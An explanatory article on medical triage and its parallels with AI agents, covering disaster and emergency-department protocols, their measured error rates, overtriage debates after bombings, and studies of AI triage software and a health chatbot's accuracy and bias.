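# Time-critical decisions by AI agents and the ethics of medical triage

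## What triage is and why AI agents face a similar problem

Triage is sorting people by priority when not everyone can be helped at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and once referred to sorting farm produce. Today it is a medical term. Nurses triage patients arriving at emergency departments, paramedics do it at disaster scenes, and intensive-care staff do it when beds run out. Software and robots have begun to do some of this work. Some machines outside medicine, such as driverless cars, also have to act on poor information when waiting does harm.

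After the Manchester Arena bombing on 22 May 2017, very few medics were at the scene to treat a large number of casualties. The bomb exploded at 22:31 in the City Room, a foyer, as people were leaving a concert. Twenty-two people died. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) recorded 237 survivors with physical injuries, 91 of them seriously or very seriously hurt. The regional ambulance service had 319 vehicles that night and could send seven immediately. The first paramedic, Patrick Ennis, entered the City Room at 22:53, and two colleagues joined him at 23:15. No other paramedics went in, because the service feared a gunman or a second bomb, as ITV's *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2021) reported from the hearings. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the wounded out on metal railings and billboards.

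Ennis did not start treating people. He told the hearings that doing so would have been "not appropriate" because he first had to understand the scene. This was in line with ambulance policy, which makes the first paramedic at a major incident its temporary commander, with instructions to assess the scene, report to the control room and not treat anyone. Triage comes next, followed by most of the treatment. The reasoning is that a paramedic who stops to treat the nearest casualty may never find the one who needs help most.

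That order harms whoever is bleeding in the meantime. John Atkinson, a 28-year-old care worker, lay on the floor of the City Room for up to 50 minutes with a stranger's belt round his leg as a tourniquet. According to STV News' *Manchester bombing victim 'may have lived' with better rescue response*, nobody saw any of the three paramedics attend to him, and he had a cardiac arrest 76 minutes after the blast. He died, but he could have survived. Lucy Jarvis reached the casualty clearing station in the railway station next door, where staff ranked her "orange". She vomited during a two-hour wait on the concourse floor. Then her status changed to "red" and a crew took her to an ambulance at once. Repeating triage like this when a patient's condition or the available resources change is called reassessment.

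### Where triage happens

*Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) defines triage more narrowly than people often do when they use the word for any choice about scarce care. The definition has three conditions. First, care must be at least modestly scarce. Second, a health worker must assess each patient individually, usually in a brief examination, so a legislature dividing up a health budget is not doing triage. Third, the worker must follow an established plan rather than decide on a whim. Some care must also be available, because sorting patients is pointless without it.

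Triage is mildest in an ordinary emergency department. A nurse ranks patients as they arrive. The most urgent go first, and the rest follow roughly in order of arrival. The department can eventually treat everyone, though some patients tire of waiting and go home.

A mass-casualty event such as a motorway pile-up or a large house fire strains the local medical system, which can usually still treat everyone. A disaster overwhelms the system, and some people go untreated. The World Medical Association's triage scheme, which Iserson and Moskop describe, puts these people in a category called "expectant", with a black tag and no priority. The category includes people whom nobody could save "in the specific circumstances of time and place", and also complex surgical cases that would force a doctor to choose between one patient and others. A black tag therefore depends on the shortage as well as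 the patient's condition, and the same wound could get a red tag, for immediate treatment, if more surgeons were available.

Crisis standards of care are rules that replace normal medical practice when resources cannot meet need. Even on a normal day, hospitals are supposed to give intensive-care beds to the patients who can benefit most. Under crisis standards, priority can shift from the "sickest first" to those "most likely to survive", according to a clinical guide quoted in the epigraph of *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), an economics paper on triage. Staff then refuse beds to some patients they would have admitted before the crisis.

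*Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* gives the slogans clinicians use for this change of aim, which are "the best for everyone" in emergency departments and "the best for the most" in disaster medicine.

### How the aims changed

Triage originally ranked the wounded by urgency alone, regardless of whether the surgeon was likely to succeed. Before the reforms of Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the French armies of the Revolution and of Napoleon, armies left the wounded where they fell until the fighting stopped. *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (Turner and Shah, 2024) puts the usual delay at 24 to 36 hours. Larrey's horse-drawn "flying ambulances" cut it to about an hour at their best. At the field hospital, he ranked soldiers by how urgently their wounds needed treatment, "without regard to rank or distinction", and he treated enemy soldiers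 too.

In 1846, the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed that surgeons concentrate on patients who needed immediate treatment and would probably benefit from it, and put off both the lightly wounded and those likely to die even with treatment. A surgical manual from the First World War added the surgeon's time as a consideration. If one urgent case would take as long as a dozen others almost as urgent, that patient might have to wait, even at the risk of death.

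Other military planners of the same war aimed instead to get men back into the fight. One handbook listed the "conservation of manpower" as the first object of triage and the interest of the sick and wounded as the second. The best-known case came in 1943, when the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa. According to Iserson and Moskop, American military doctors gave the drug to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could soon return to duty, ahead of soldiers with infected war wounds.

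The first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments dates only from the mid-1960s. These hospitals adopted a rule close to Larrey's, but without a military aim. Over the history of triage, the procedure stayed much the same (look briefly, assign a category, move on) while its aim changed several times. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) contrasts a system designed to save as many lives as possible with one designed to return as many soldiers as possible to combat. Both count as efficient, but they can rank the same two patients in opposite orders. A later section compares the principles of allocation used to decide which aim is right.

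### The working vocabulary

A patient's *acuity* is how urgently they need care. Triage is an estimate of acuity under time pressure, and the estimate can be too low or too high. *Undertriage* means ranking a patient as less urgent than they are, which harms that patient by making them wait too long. *Overtriage* means ranking a patient as more urgent than they are. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* describes how overtriage uses up resources quickly and delays treatment for other people. For a given method of assessment, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other.

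An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step human direction. The *default state* is what goes on happening in the world while nobody intervenes; in the City Room, people went on bleeding. A *fallback action* is what a machine is preset to do when it cannot decide or continue, such as stopping, calling a person or sending the case to a queue. The default state and the fallback action are easy to confuse because designers often choose "stop" as the fallback. When a machine stops, what happens to the people concerned depends on the default state.

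### Three machines with a triage officer's problem

*AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes how software that ranks emergency patients has spread through emergency departments, nurse phone lines, patient portals and the chatbots people consult. The software's first estimate can determine whether someone reaches a clinician quickly, gets advice on self-care or has their message left unread in an inbox. A program that only shows a nurse a score is hardly an agent, but it comes closer to being one when its score moves patients up or down the queue and nobody checks. Basu does not object to software sorting people, since any service with finite capacity has to sort, and one that refused would in effect be sorting by who came first or complained most.

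A rescue robot faces a similar problem because it can't search the next room while it hovers over one casualty. Movement, blood, dirt and clothing also interfere with its remote measurements of a body. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a competition in which teams built drones, ground robots and algorithms to find casualties and assess them for human medics, in smoke, in bad light and inside multi-storey buildings. In the finals, the team RoboScout won $1.5 million for saving the most lives on the course where machines and medics worked together.

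The third machine is a driverless car whose sensors pick up a shape in the road that could be a fallen load or a person lying down. As the car gets closer, it can brake, steer round the shape or carry on. The likeness to triage is weaker here because no patients are waiting, and the scarce resources are time and safe road space. Still, the car has to act before it can identify the object, and stopping is not always safe, for instance if the car blocks an ambulance.

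| | In short supply | Unknown | Default state | Possible fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paramedic at a disaster | Trained hands, stretchers, ambulances | Whose injuries are about to kill them | Casualties deteriorate | A special tag for doubtful cases |
| Ranking software | Clinicians' time | What is causing the symptoms | The illness runs its course in the waiting room | Pass the case to a nurse |
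| Rescue robot | Search time, medics to send | Who is alive, and how badly hurt | Casualties lie unfound | Report "cannot tell" |
| Driverless car | Seconds, safe space | What the object is | Traffic keeps moving | Stop, or pull over |

The fallbacks in the first and third rows have real counterparts. START, a fast sorting protocol for responders with little training, suggests a blue tag for casualties whom a responder might otherwise wrongly give up as beyond saving. These casualties then wait behind the most urgent patients. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a drone triage system with a "violet" category for cases where it would be unethical to declare someone dead from a distance. Both tags keep casualties from being given up for dead when there is doubt, but someone still has to go and check on them.

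A triage officer (the health worker who does the sorting) also resembles an AI agent in mostly carrying out a plan that other people wrote and chose to use. The officer may not assign categories at will, does not ask patients for consent and cannot put one patient's interests first as a family doctor would. The officer also may not wait for moral certainty because, as Moskop and Iserson write, "inaction is often the worst of the available options". An AI agent's plan is in its code, training and settings, and the agent too ranks people who had no say in the ranking. It will not hesitate out of moral doubt, but a badly chosen fallback can also leave a casualty without help.

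### Two differences to keep in mind

A triage officer sorts only the patients in front of them, while a machine applies one policy to thousands of cases, so even a small error rate can affect many people. Basu cites an audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 American emergency departments, where staff ranked patients on a standard five-level index. The undertriage rate was 3.3%, or 176,131 people. Many different staff made those errors. One nurse's blind spot affects only that nurse's patients, and a colleague may catch the mistake. But if a program misreads patients who can only say that they feel "just off", it does so in every hospital that runs it, and checking with a second copy would not help. Human errors can also run in one direction across a whole health system. In the same audit, staff undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients. A program does have the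 advantage that a correction can reach every copy overnight, whereas staff habits take longer to change.

The other difference is that a machine cannot be held responsible as a clinician can. A triage officer can be identified, can explain a decision to an inquiry and may lose a licence over it. With an autonomous system, Longo writes, everyone involved can shift the blame. The designers can say they built only an early framework, the testers that it met the requirements, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operator that the system acted by itself. The system "cannot answer at all". Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. The European Union's AI Act classes software for emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, but a supervisor in name only does not close the gap. Such a supervisor may become what Longo, borrowing a term, calls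 a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. For example, a nurse with a few seconds to confirm a ranking may be blamed for a threshold that a developer set.

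## How triage protocols sort patients and how often they err

A triage protocol is a fixed series of checks that assigns a patient to a category. At a disaster scene, a firefighter with little medical training may have to do the checks in the dark, in about half a minute per person. A hospital nurse has a few minutes, some equipment and the patient's own account, so hospital protocols leave more to judgement. Staff using either kind put many patients in the wrong category, though how many depends heavily on how the correct category is defined.

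### START, step by step

The fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the most popular disaster triage system in the world. The responder first tells everyone who can walk to move to a set place, and these people get green tags ("minor"). The responder then goes to each of the others and works through the checks in the *START Adult Triage Algorithm* from the US health department (HHS). FPnotebook, a medical reference site, gives further detail about the airway.

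1. The responder checks for breathing. If there is none, they reposition the head to open the airway. A casualty who then starts to breathe gets a red tag ("immediate"), and one who does not gets a black tag.
2. A casualty breathing faster than 30 times a minute gets a red tag.
3. The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses a fingernail and watches the colour return. If there is no pulse, or the colour takes more than two seconds, the tag is red and the responder controls any bleeding.
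4. The responder gives a simple order, such as "squeeze my hand". A casualty who cannot follow it gets a red tag.
5. Anyone left gets a yellow tag ("delayed").

The first failed check determines the patient's category, so the responder never has to diagnose anyone. *START Triage* (2022), a pocket card from IAVOAD, abbreviates the criteria as "R – 30, P – 2, M – Can do" (respiration, perfusion, mental status). Its instructions are to find the colour, stop, tag and move on.

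A man lying beside an overturned coach with a broken thigh can't walk, so he isn't green. He is breathing 24 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand, so he gets a yellow tag. HHS defines yellow as covering serious and even life-threatening injuries that should not get much worse for several hours. But a broken thigh can bleed heavily inside the leg. If someone checks him again after twenty minutes and finds no pulse at the wrist, he fails the pulse check and becomes red. The responder who tagged him yellow made no mistake, because the pulse was still there at the first check.

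The checks stand in for better measurements that take too long. The wrist pulse, for example, replaces a blood pressure reading. START originally used the fingernail test, but responders can't see a nail change colour in the dark, and cold skin gives misleading results. According to the background notes to the *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a 1996 revision switched to the wrist pulse, which was reported to be more accurate, especially in the cold. When Garner and colleagues applied several protocols to the records of 1,144 trauma patients, the two best predictors of critical injury were blood pressure and the ability to obey commands, which START tests with a simple hand squeeze.

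### What SALT changes

A committee of American emergency doctors, surgeons and ambulance staff reviewed nine existing protocols and concluded that none had enough evidence behind it to become a national standard. Its report, *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), combined parts of most of them into SALT, which stands for sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport.

Under SALT, the responder first shouts for those who can walk to go to a set place, then for the rest to wave. The responder then individually assesses people who did neither, along with anyone who is obviously bleeding heavily, followed by those who waved and finally the walkers. START gives a green tag to anyone who can walk, and critics had pointed out that some walkers have injuries that need prompt treatment. The committee also hoped that a clear destination would stop walkers from going on their own to the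 nearest hospital and filling it before the badly hurt arrived. Responders may examine a deaf person or a small child too early, which the committee thought acceptable.

A responder using SALT then gives certain treatments before choosing a tag, but only if trained to give them and if the equipment is within reach. The treatments are controlling major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing air trapped under pressure in the chest, and injecting an antidote. START already includes opening the airway and some control of bleeding, but SALT makes treatment a formal stage. This stage is meant for injuries like the one to John Atkinson's leg in the City Room. The committee picked treatments that are quick and can greatly improve survival, but acknowledged that data on their use in real mass-casualty events were lacking.

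The other large change is that SALT has a grey tag for people who are alive but probably beyond help, and reserves black for the dead. START has one black tag, which HHS labels "expectant" and the IAVOAD card labels "deceased". On the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, if a casualty fails any check on commands, pulse, breathing or bleeding, the responder must then answer "Likely to survive given current resources?" The tag is red if the answer is yes and grey if it is no. An unconscious woman with a severe head injury who is still breathing is always red under START, but under SALT she might be red with sixteen ambulances at the scene and grey with four.

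That judgement is hard for someone with little training. The committee therefore allowed first responders to skip the grey category and tag such people red until a more experienced colleague arrived. It gave the category its own colour so that staff could find these patients again when more help came and offer resuscitation, or at least comfort. The extra judgement has not obviously improved accuracy. Franc and colleagues cite recent studies in which users of SALT placed between 52% and 79% of casualties correctly, which is no better than the results for START.

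### Sorting in the emergency department

Over 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which dates from 1998. It has five levels, with level I the most urgent. The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention (level I), and then whether the situation is high-risk, for instance because the patient is newly confused or in severe distress (level II). The nurse assigns everyone else a level based on how many kinds of resources they are expected to use: two or more for level III, one for level IV and none for level V. If a level III patient's pulse, breathing or oxygen reading is worrying, the nurse considers moving them up to level II.

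Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, explain that staff count types of resource, so five blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a CT scan are two. X-rays and intravenous fluids count, but tablets, crutches, splints and simple wound care do not. A patient with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and a splint is therefore level IV. The lower three levels reflect the work a patient will bring as much as the danger they are in, which helps a department send simple cases to a separate fast track. The handbook sets a maximum wait only for the top two levels, immediate for I and ten minutes for II.

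The Manchester Triage System, which British hospitals developed in the 1990s, sorts patients by their signs and symptoms and takes no account of resources. The nurse picks one of about fifty charts according to the main complaint, such as chest pain, headache or a fall. Each chart lists signs in order of urgency, starting with threats to life, and the first sign that the nurse cannot rule out determines the category. Each category has a target time for seeing a clinician: immediately for red, 10 minutes for orange, one hour for yellow, two hours for green and four hours for blue. The ESI sets no target time for level III patients.

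Comparisons between triage systems are hard to interpret. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a study of several emergency departments that used the Netherlands Triage Standard, Manchester or ESI. The figure for in-hospital deaths among patients in the least urgent category was 12.4% for the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% for Manchester and 0.8% for ESI. ESI had the lowest figure, but its least urgent level is for patients who should need no tests, and few such patients are about to die. A death weeks later also doesn't prove that the patient needed a doctor within minutes. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 overview, puts the accuracy of the main five-level systems at 56% to 87% and finds that none is clearly best.

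### How accurate START is

Franc and colleagues pooled the studies of START in adults up to March 2020. They found 32, of which 24 gave full counts of correct tags. On average, users put 73% of casualties in the right category, overtriaged 14% and undertriaged 10%. These figures don't add up to 100% because fewer studies reported the errors. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. By category, it was 87% for green casualties, 85% for black, 80% for red and 66% for yellow. They concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool.

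Most of these studies used actors in make-up, paper exercises or virtual reality, and those that named a standard of correctness usually relied on expert opinion. They mainly measured whether people apply the flowchart as an expert would. This is useful to measure because training can improve it. In one written test, ambulance staff's scores rose from 55% to 75% after a two-hour lesson. But a high score doesn't show that the flowchart itself is good, since people could score 100% by applying a poor one perfectly.

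After a train crash in the United States in 2002, Kahn and colleagues compared the START tags of 132 patients with what later happened to them. *Mass Casualty Triage* reports that responders had tagged 64 patients correctly (48%), overtriaged 65, which is the safer error, and undertriaged only 3. In *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, researchers applied START to the records of 105 people who came to one hospital after an earthquake. START predicted who could go home moderately well, about as well as the hospital's own five-level scale did.

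Much larger studies have used ordinary trauma patients. They usually measure the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a more urgent category than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 guideline review, includes a study of 195,709 patients in which START scored 0.80 for adults under 65. In another study, of 530,695 patients, START scored 0.846, and moving everyone over 75 from green to yellow raised this to 0.858. START does therefore identify patients in real danger, but these patients arrived one at a time, and nobody had to tag them in a crowd.

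### How accurate the Emergency Severity Index is

The audit of 5.3 million visits mentioned earlier is the 2023 study by Sax and colleagues, who used Kaiser Permanente's records from northern California between 2016 and 2020. To define mistakes, they had a panel of doctors and nurses rank treatments by how critical they are. A program then checked whether each patient's treatment and use of resources matched the level the nurse had given. A level III patient who needed a breathing tube, for example, counted as undertriaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's results agreed with it on 96% of them.

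By this standard, nurses misplaced 32.2% of patients, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The low undertriage rate understates the risk to critically ill patients, because most people in an emergency department are not critically ill and so cannot be dangerously undertriaged. Nurses put only 66% of the patients who needed a critical treatment in level I or II. About 28,400 patients needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival or met a similar criterion. Nurses placed 47% of them in level II, where patients still wait briefly, and 14% in levels III to V.

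These numbers are somewhat harsh because they rely on hindsight, so a patient who suddenly got worse after triage can count as the nurse's error. The measure also partly depends on the ranking, because a doctor may order more tests for a patient labeled urgent. Sax and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the undertriage cases might matter less clinically. They studied version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

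Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients. They counted patients as critically ill if they died soon afterwards or went to intensive care. Nurses had given an urgent level to about 82% of each group, so they missed nearly one in five. This figure is higher than the 66% in California, probably partly because the definition of critical illness there was stricter and more detailed.

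The harm from undertriage depends on what the emergency department does next. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) followed 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. For patients with a tear in the aorta, undertriage was associated with a delay of 8.9 minutes in ordering a CT scan and 33.3 minutes in ordering medication. For patients with bleeding around the brain, the delays were 2.4 and 17.6 minutes. Undertriaged patients with a major heart attack had no statistically significant delay in their first tests. The researchers think this is probably because staff do an electrocardiogram quickly and consistently for these patients whatever their triage level, which suggests that a cheap test for everyone with a certain complaint can make up for a wrong triage level.

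### Who gets the wrong category

Sax and colleagues (2023) still found racial differences after adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and hospital. Black patients had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than White patients, in addition to the higher rate of undertriage already described. Errors in both directions suggest that nurses' estimates of urgency were less consistent for Black patients as well as lower. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be undertriaged, a wider gap than for race alone. Men fared worse than women, and people from poorer neighbourhoods fared slightly worse than others. Patients on insulin or similar diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk of undertriage, which a flag in the record could reduce.

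In California, patients aged 80 and over had a third less risk of undertriage than those under 30. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital and also found that nurses missed a smaller share of critically ill patients among those over 80 (11.1%, against 14.0% at ages 18 to 64). But they did so by ranking over half of all patients over 80 as urgent, and the rankings separated sicker from less sick patients less well in that group, scoring 0.754 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.818 for the younger group. A level III patient over 80 was about three and a half times as likely to die or need early intensive care as a younger patient at the same level. Because serious illness is much more common in old age, nurses also missed more cases per 100 visits among patients over 80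 (1.42, against 0.55 in the younger group).

Ambulance crews also undertriage older patients more often. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma*, by Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, includes a Dutch study in which crews undertriaged 21.6% of badly injured patients overall and 38.6% of those over 65.

### Why trauma systems accept overtriage

An ambulance crew that takes a bruised driver to a trauma centre (overtriage) uses up an hour of a surgical team's time. If the crew takes a driver with a ruptured spleen to a small hospital without surgeons (undertriage), the driver may die. Crews often cannot tell the two apart at the roadside, so a rule that sends nearly all seriously injured patients to trauma centres will also send many with minor injuries. The American College of Surgeons, which sets the standards for American trauma centres, aims for undertriage of no more than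 5% and accepts overtriage of 25% to 35% to achieve it. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, estimates that reducing dangerous undertriage to zero requires overtriage of about 50%. The right balance depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, and a later section gives the formula.

Crews rarely meet the 5% target. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* lists six studies in which crews using the College's field scheme or a Dutch version of it undertriaged between 10.9% and 37% of patients with major injuries. Overtriage ranged from 3% to 76.6%.

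The argument for generous overtriage also assumes that the hospital has room. When it does, examining the bruised driver doesn't take care away from other patients. After a bombing, a hundred lightly hurt people may arrive at once, and a surgeon can't operate on the few who are dying while checking the others.

### Overtriage and deaths after bombings

In a 2002 paper, Frykberg argued that overtriage can itself cause deaths in a disaster. Overtriage here means the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured. The paper listed ten bombings, or groups of bombings whose casualties were treated at one hospital. An earlier review, *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988), covered 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties and found that death rates among the critically injured rose with overtriage.

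| Bombing | Critically injured survivors | Overtriage | Deaths among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guildford pubs, 1974 | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham pubs, 1974 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
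| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

The correlation is very high, at 0.92, and Frykberg took it to confirm that overtriage increases deaths. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table includes only 37 deaths and the correlation gives each row the same weight. Three critically injured soldiers at Cu Chi therefore count for as much as 113 people at Craigavon. If one more person had survived at Cu Chi or the Old Bailey, the death rate there would have been zero.

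The bombings also differed in ways that affect both overtriage and deaths. In Beirut a four-storey building collapsed, snipers fired on the rescuers, and the nearest full-service hospitals were in other countries. Six of the seven later deaths were among people whom rescuers took more than six hours to reach. Frykberg acknowledges that overtriage is unavoidable in such a place, because everyone has to leave by air or sea. Remoteness could therefore raise both overtriage and deaths without one causing the other.

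Overtriage is the share of people sent for immediate care who are not critical, so it depends on how many casualties are critical as well as on how accurately triage officers sort them. Suppose that officers always recognise 90% of critical casualties and wrongly send 20% of the rest for immediate care. If 30 out of 100 casualties are critical, the officers send 27 critical and 14 non-critical people, and overtriage is 34%. If only 10 are critical, they send 9 and 18, and overtriage is 67%. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) describes a computer model of a trauma system in which higher overtriage was associated with more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture, depending on what had caused it to change. The number of critical patients for each staffed treatment place had a larger effect on deaths in every scenario. Frykberg himself cites another simulation in which cutting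 overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

A large number of minor cases could still plausibly delay care for dying patients, and the bombing data are consistent with this. But the data don't show how many deaths such delays caused, or how much undertriage a disaster service should risk to prevent them.

### Why the first category is provisional

A triage category can be right when the responder assigns it and wrong half an hour later. A patient may lose his wrist pulse, or a frightened patient who was breathing too fast may calm down. A grey tag may also no longer be justified once more ambulances and surgeons reach the scene, so *Mass Casualty Triage* tells staff to re-examine grey patients often. Under its guidance, later arrivals with more training also re-sort the first responder's groups, which are broad and don't rank the patients within them. After bombings, Frykberg recommends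 a second triage site, away from the scene, where staff check the first decisions before any patient takes a hospital bed.

Hospital staff have another reason to reassess patients, because tests bring new information. Wandl and colleagues note that a simple electrocardiogram can easily move a patient from a high-risk category to a lower one. They also warn doctors and nurses to stay cautious with patients in the low categories, because many critically ill people are first placed there.

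There are few figures on how often staff revise a patient's first category. Most accuracy studies score only one tag or level per patient, so a nurse who ranks someone too low and corrects it ten minutes later can look the same in the data as one who never corrects it.

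## How well machines judge urgency in hospitals, chat and disaster zones

Triage nurses miss a noticeable share of critically ill patients, so even imperfect software could help. Its accuracy depends largely on the information it gets. Hospital software works from the pulse, blood pressure and complaint that a nurse has recorded. A chatbot has only what the patient types, and a robot at a disaster scene has to judge bleeding and breathing through cameras and radar. The tests in these settings also use different definitions of a correct answer, so it makes little sense to compare their percentages.

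### Software that advises triage nurses

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in one American health system introduced a tool that suggests a triage level to the nurse. Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data for an economic analysis and explains how the tool works. From the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known illnesses and means of arrival, the tool estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with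 a short explanation, and the nurse can ignore it.

After the launches, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space.

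Moving people down from level 3 to the fast track shortens waits if they are minor cases, but it is undertriage if they aren't. The share of patients in levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 27.3% to 24.9%, which could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. Length of stay doesn't show which. The before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence because the launches came during and just after the worst of the pandemic, when the number and mix of patients were changing anyway. Some of the researchers work for Danaher or Radiometer, which make diagnostic equipment. Revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods, so a hospital may have a financial reason to buy such a tool whether or not it helps critically ill patients.

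Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage. Only four were similar enough to pool, all on critical illness in adult emergency departments. The AI models in these four had a pooled score of 0.874, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results varied a lot between hospitals, and the expected range for a new hospital was 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI-assisted triage scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage.

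These scores measure how well a model ranks patients, but not how many critically ill people it would miss once a hospital picked a cut-off. Ashour therefore projected the effects per 10,000 visits, estimating 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These estimates depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the cut-off sits, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and likewise the high ends, a department would get three or four extra false alarms for each extra patient it caught. Trauma systems already accept a higher ratio of false alarms to patients caught when they have spare capacity.

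Most studies of this kind judge a model by what happened to the patient later, so they have the same problem with hindsight as the studies of nurses. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a patient with stroke symptoms. The nurse should put this patient near the front of the queue, even if a scan then rules out a stroke and the patient goes home. Whether a patient is admitted also depends on how well treatment works and on local habits. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may arrive close to death and go home by the evening because staff acted quickly. A model trained on outcomes would learn that this case was mild.

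Outcomes are more useful for checking whether an irrelevant detail changes the ranking. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several language models which patient to see first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful switches to the other patient in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The team made 221,556 comparisons, and the results varied a lot by model.

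The design counts every switch away from the marked patient as harm, because only patients who later deteriorated got the extra detail. Some switches might therefore reflect a fair but weak statistical link between the detail and lower risk. But such a link doesn't explain why stigmatising phrases caused more harm than neutral phrases for the same idea in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, since a change of wording adds no information about the patient's body.

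### Chatbots that advise patients

A chatbot's advice goes straight to the patient, without the nurse who can catch a hospital tool's mistakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This gave 960 answers. Three doctors set the correct answer on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

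In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 48 hours. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 65% to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

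The 52% figure comes from two stories. One describes a man whose asthma attack has lasted twelve hours despite four uses of his inhaler, and the other describes a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and it got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, the undertriage rate is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its real users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

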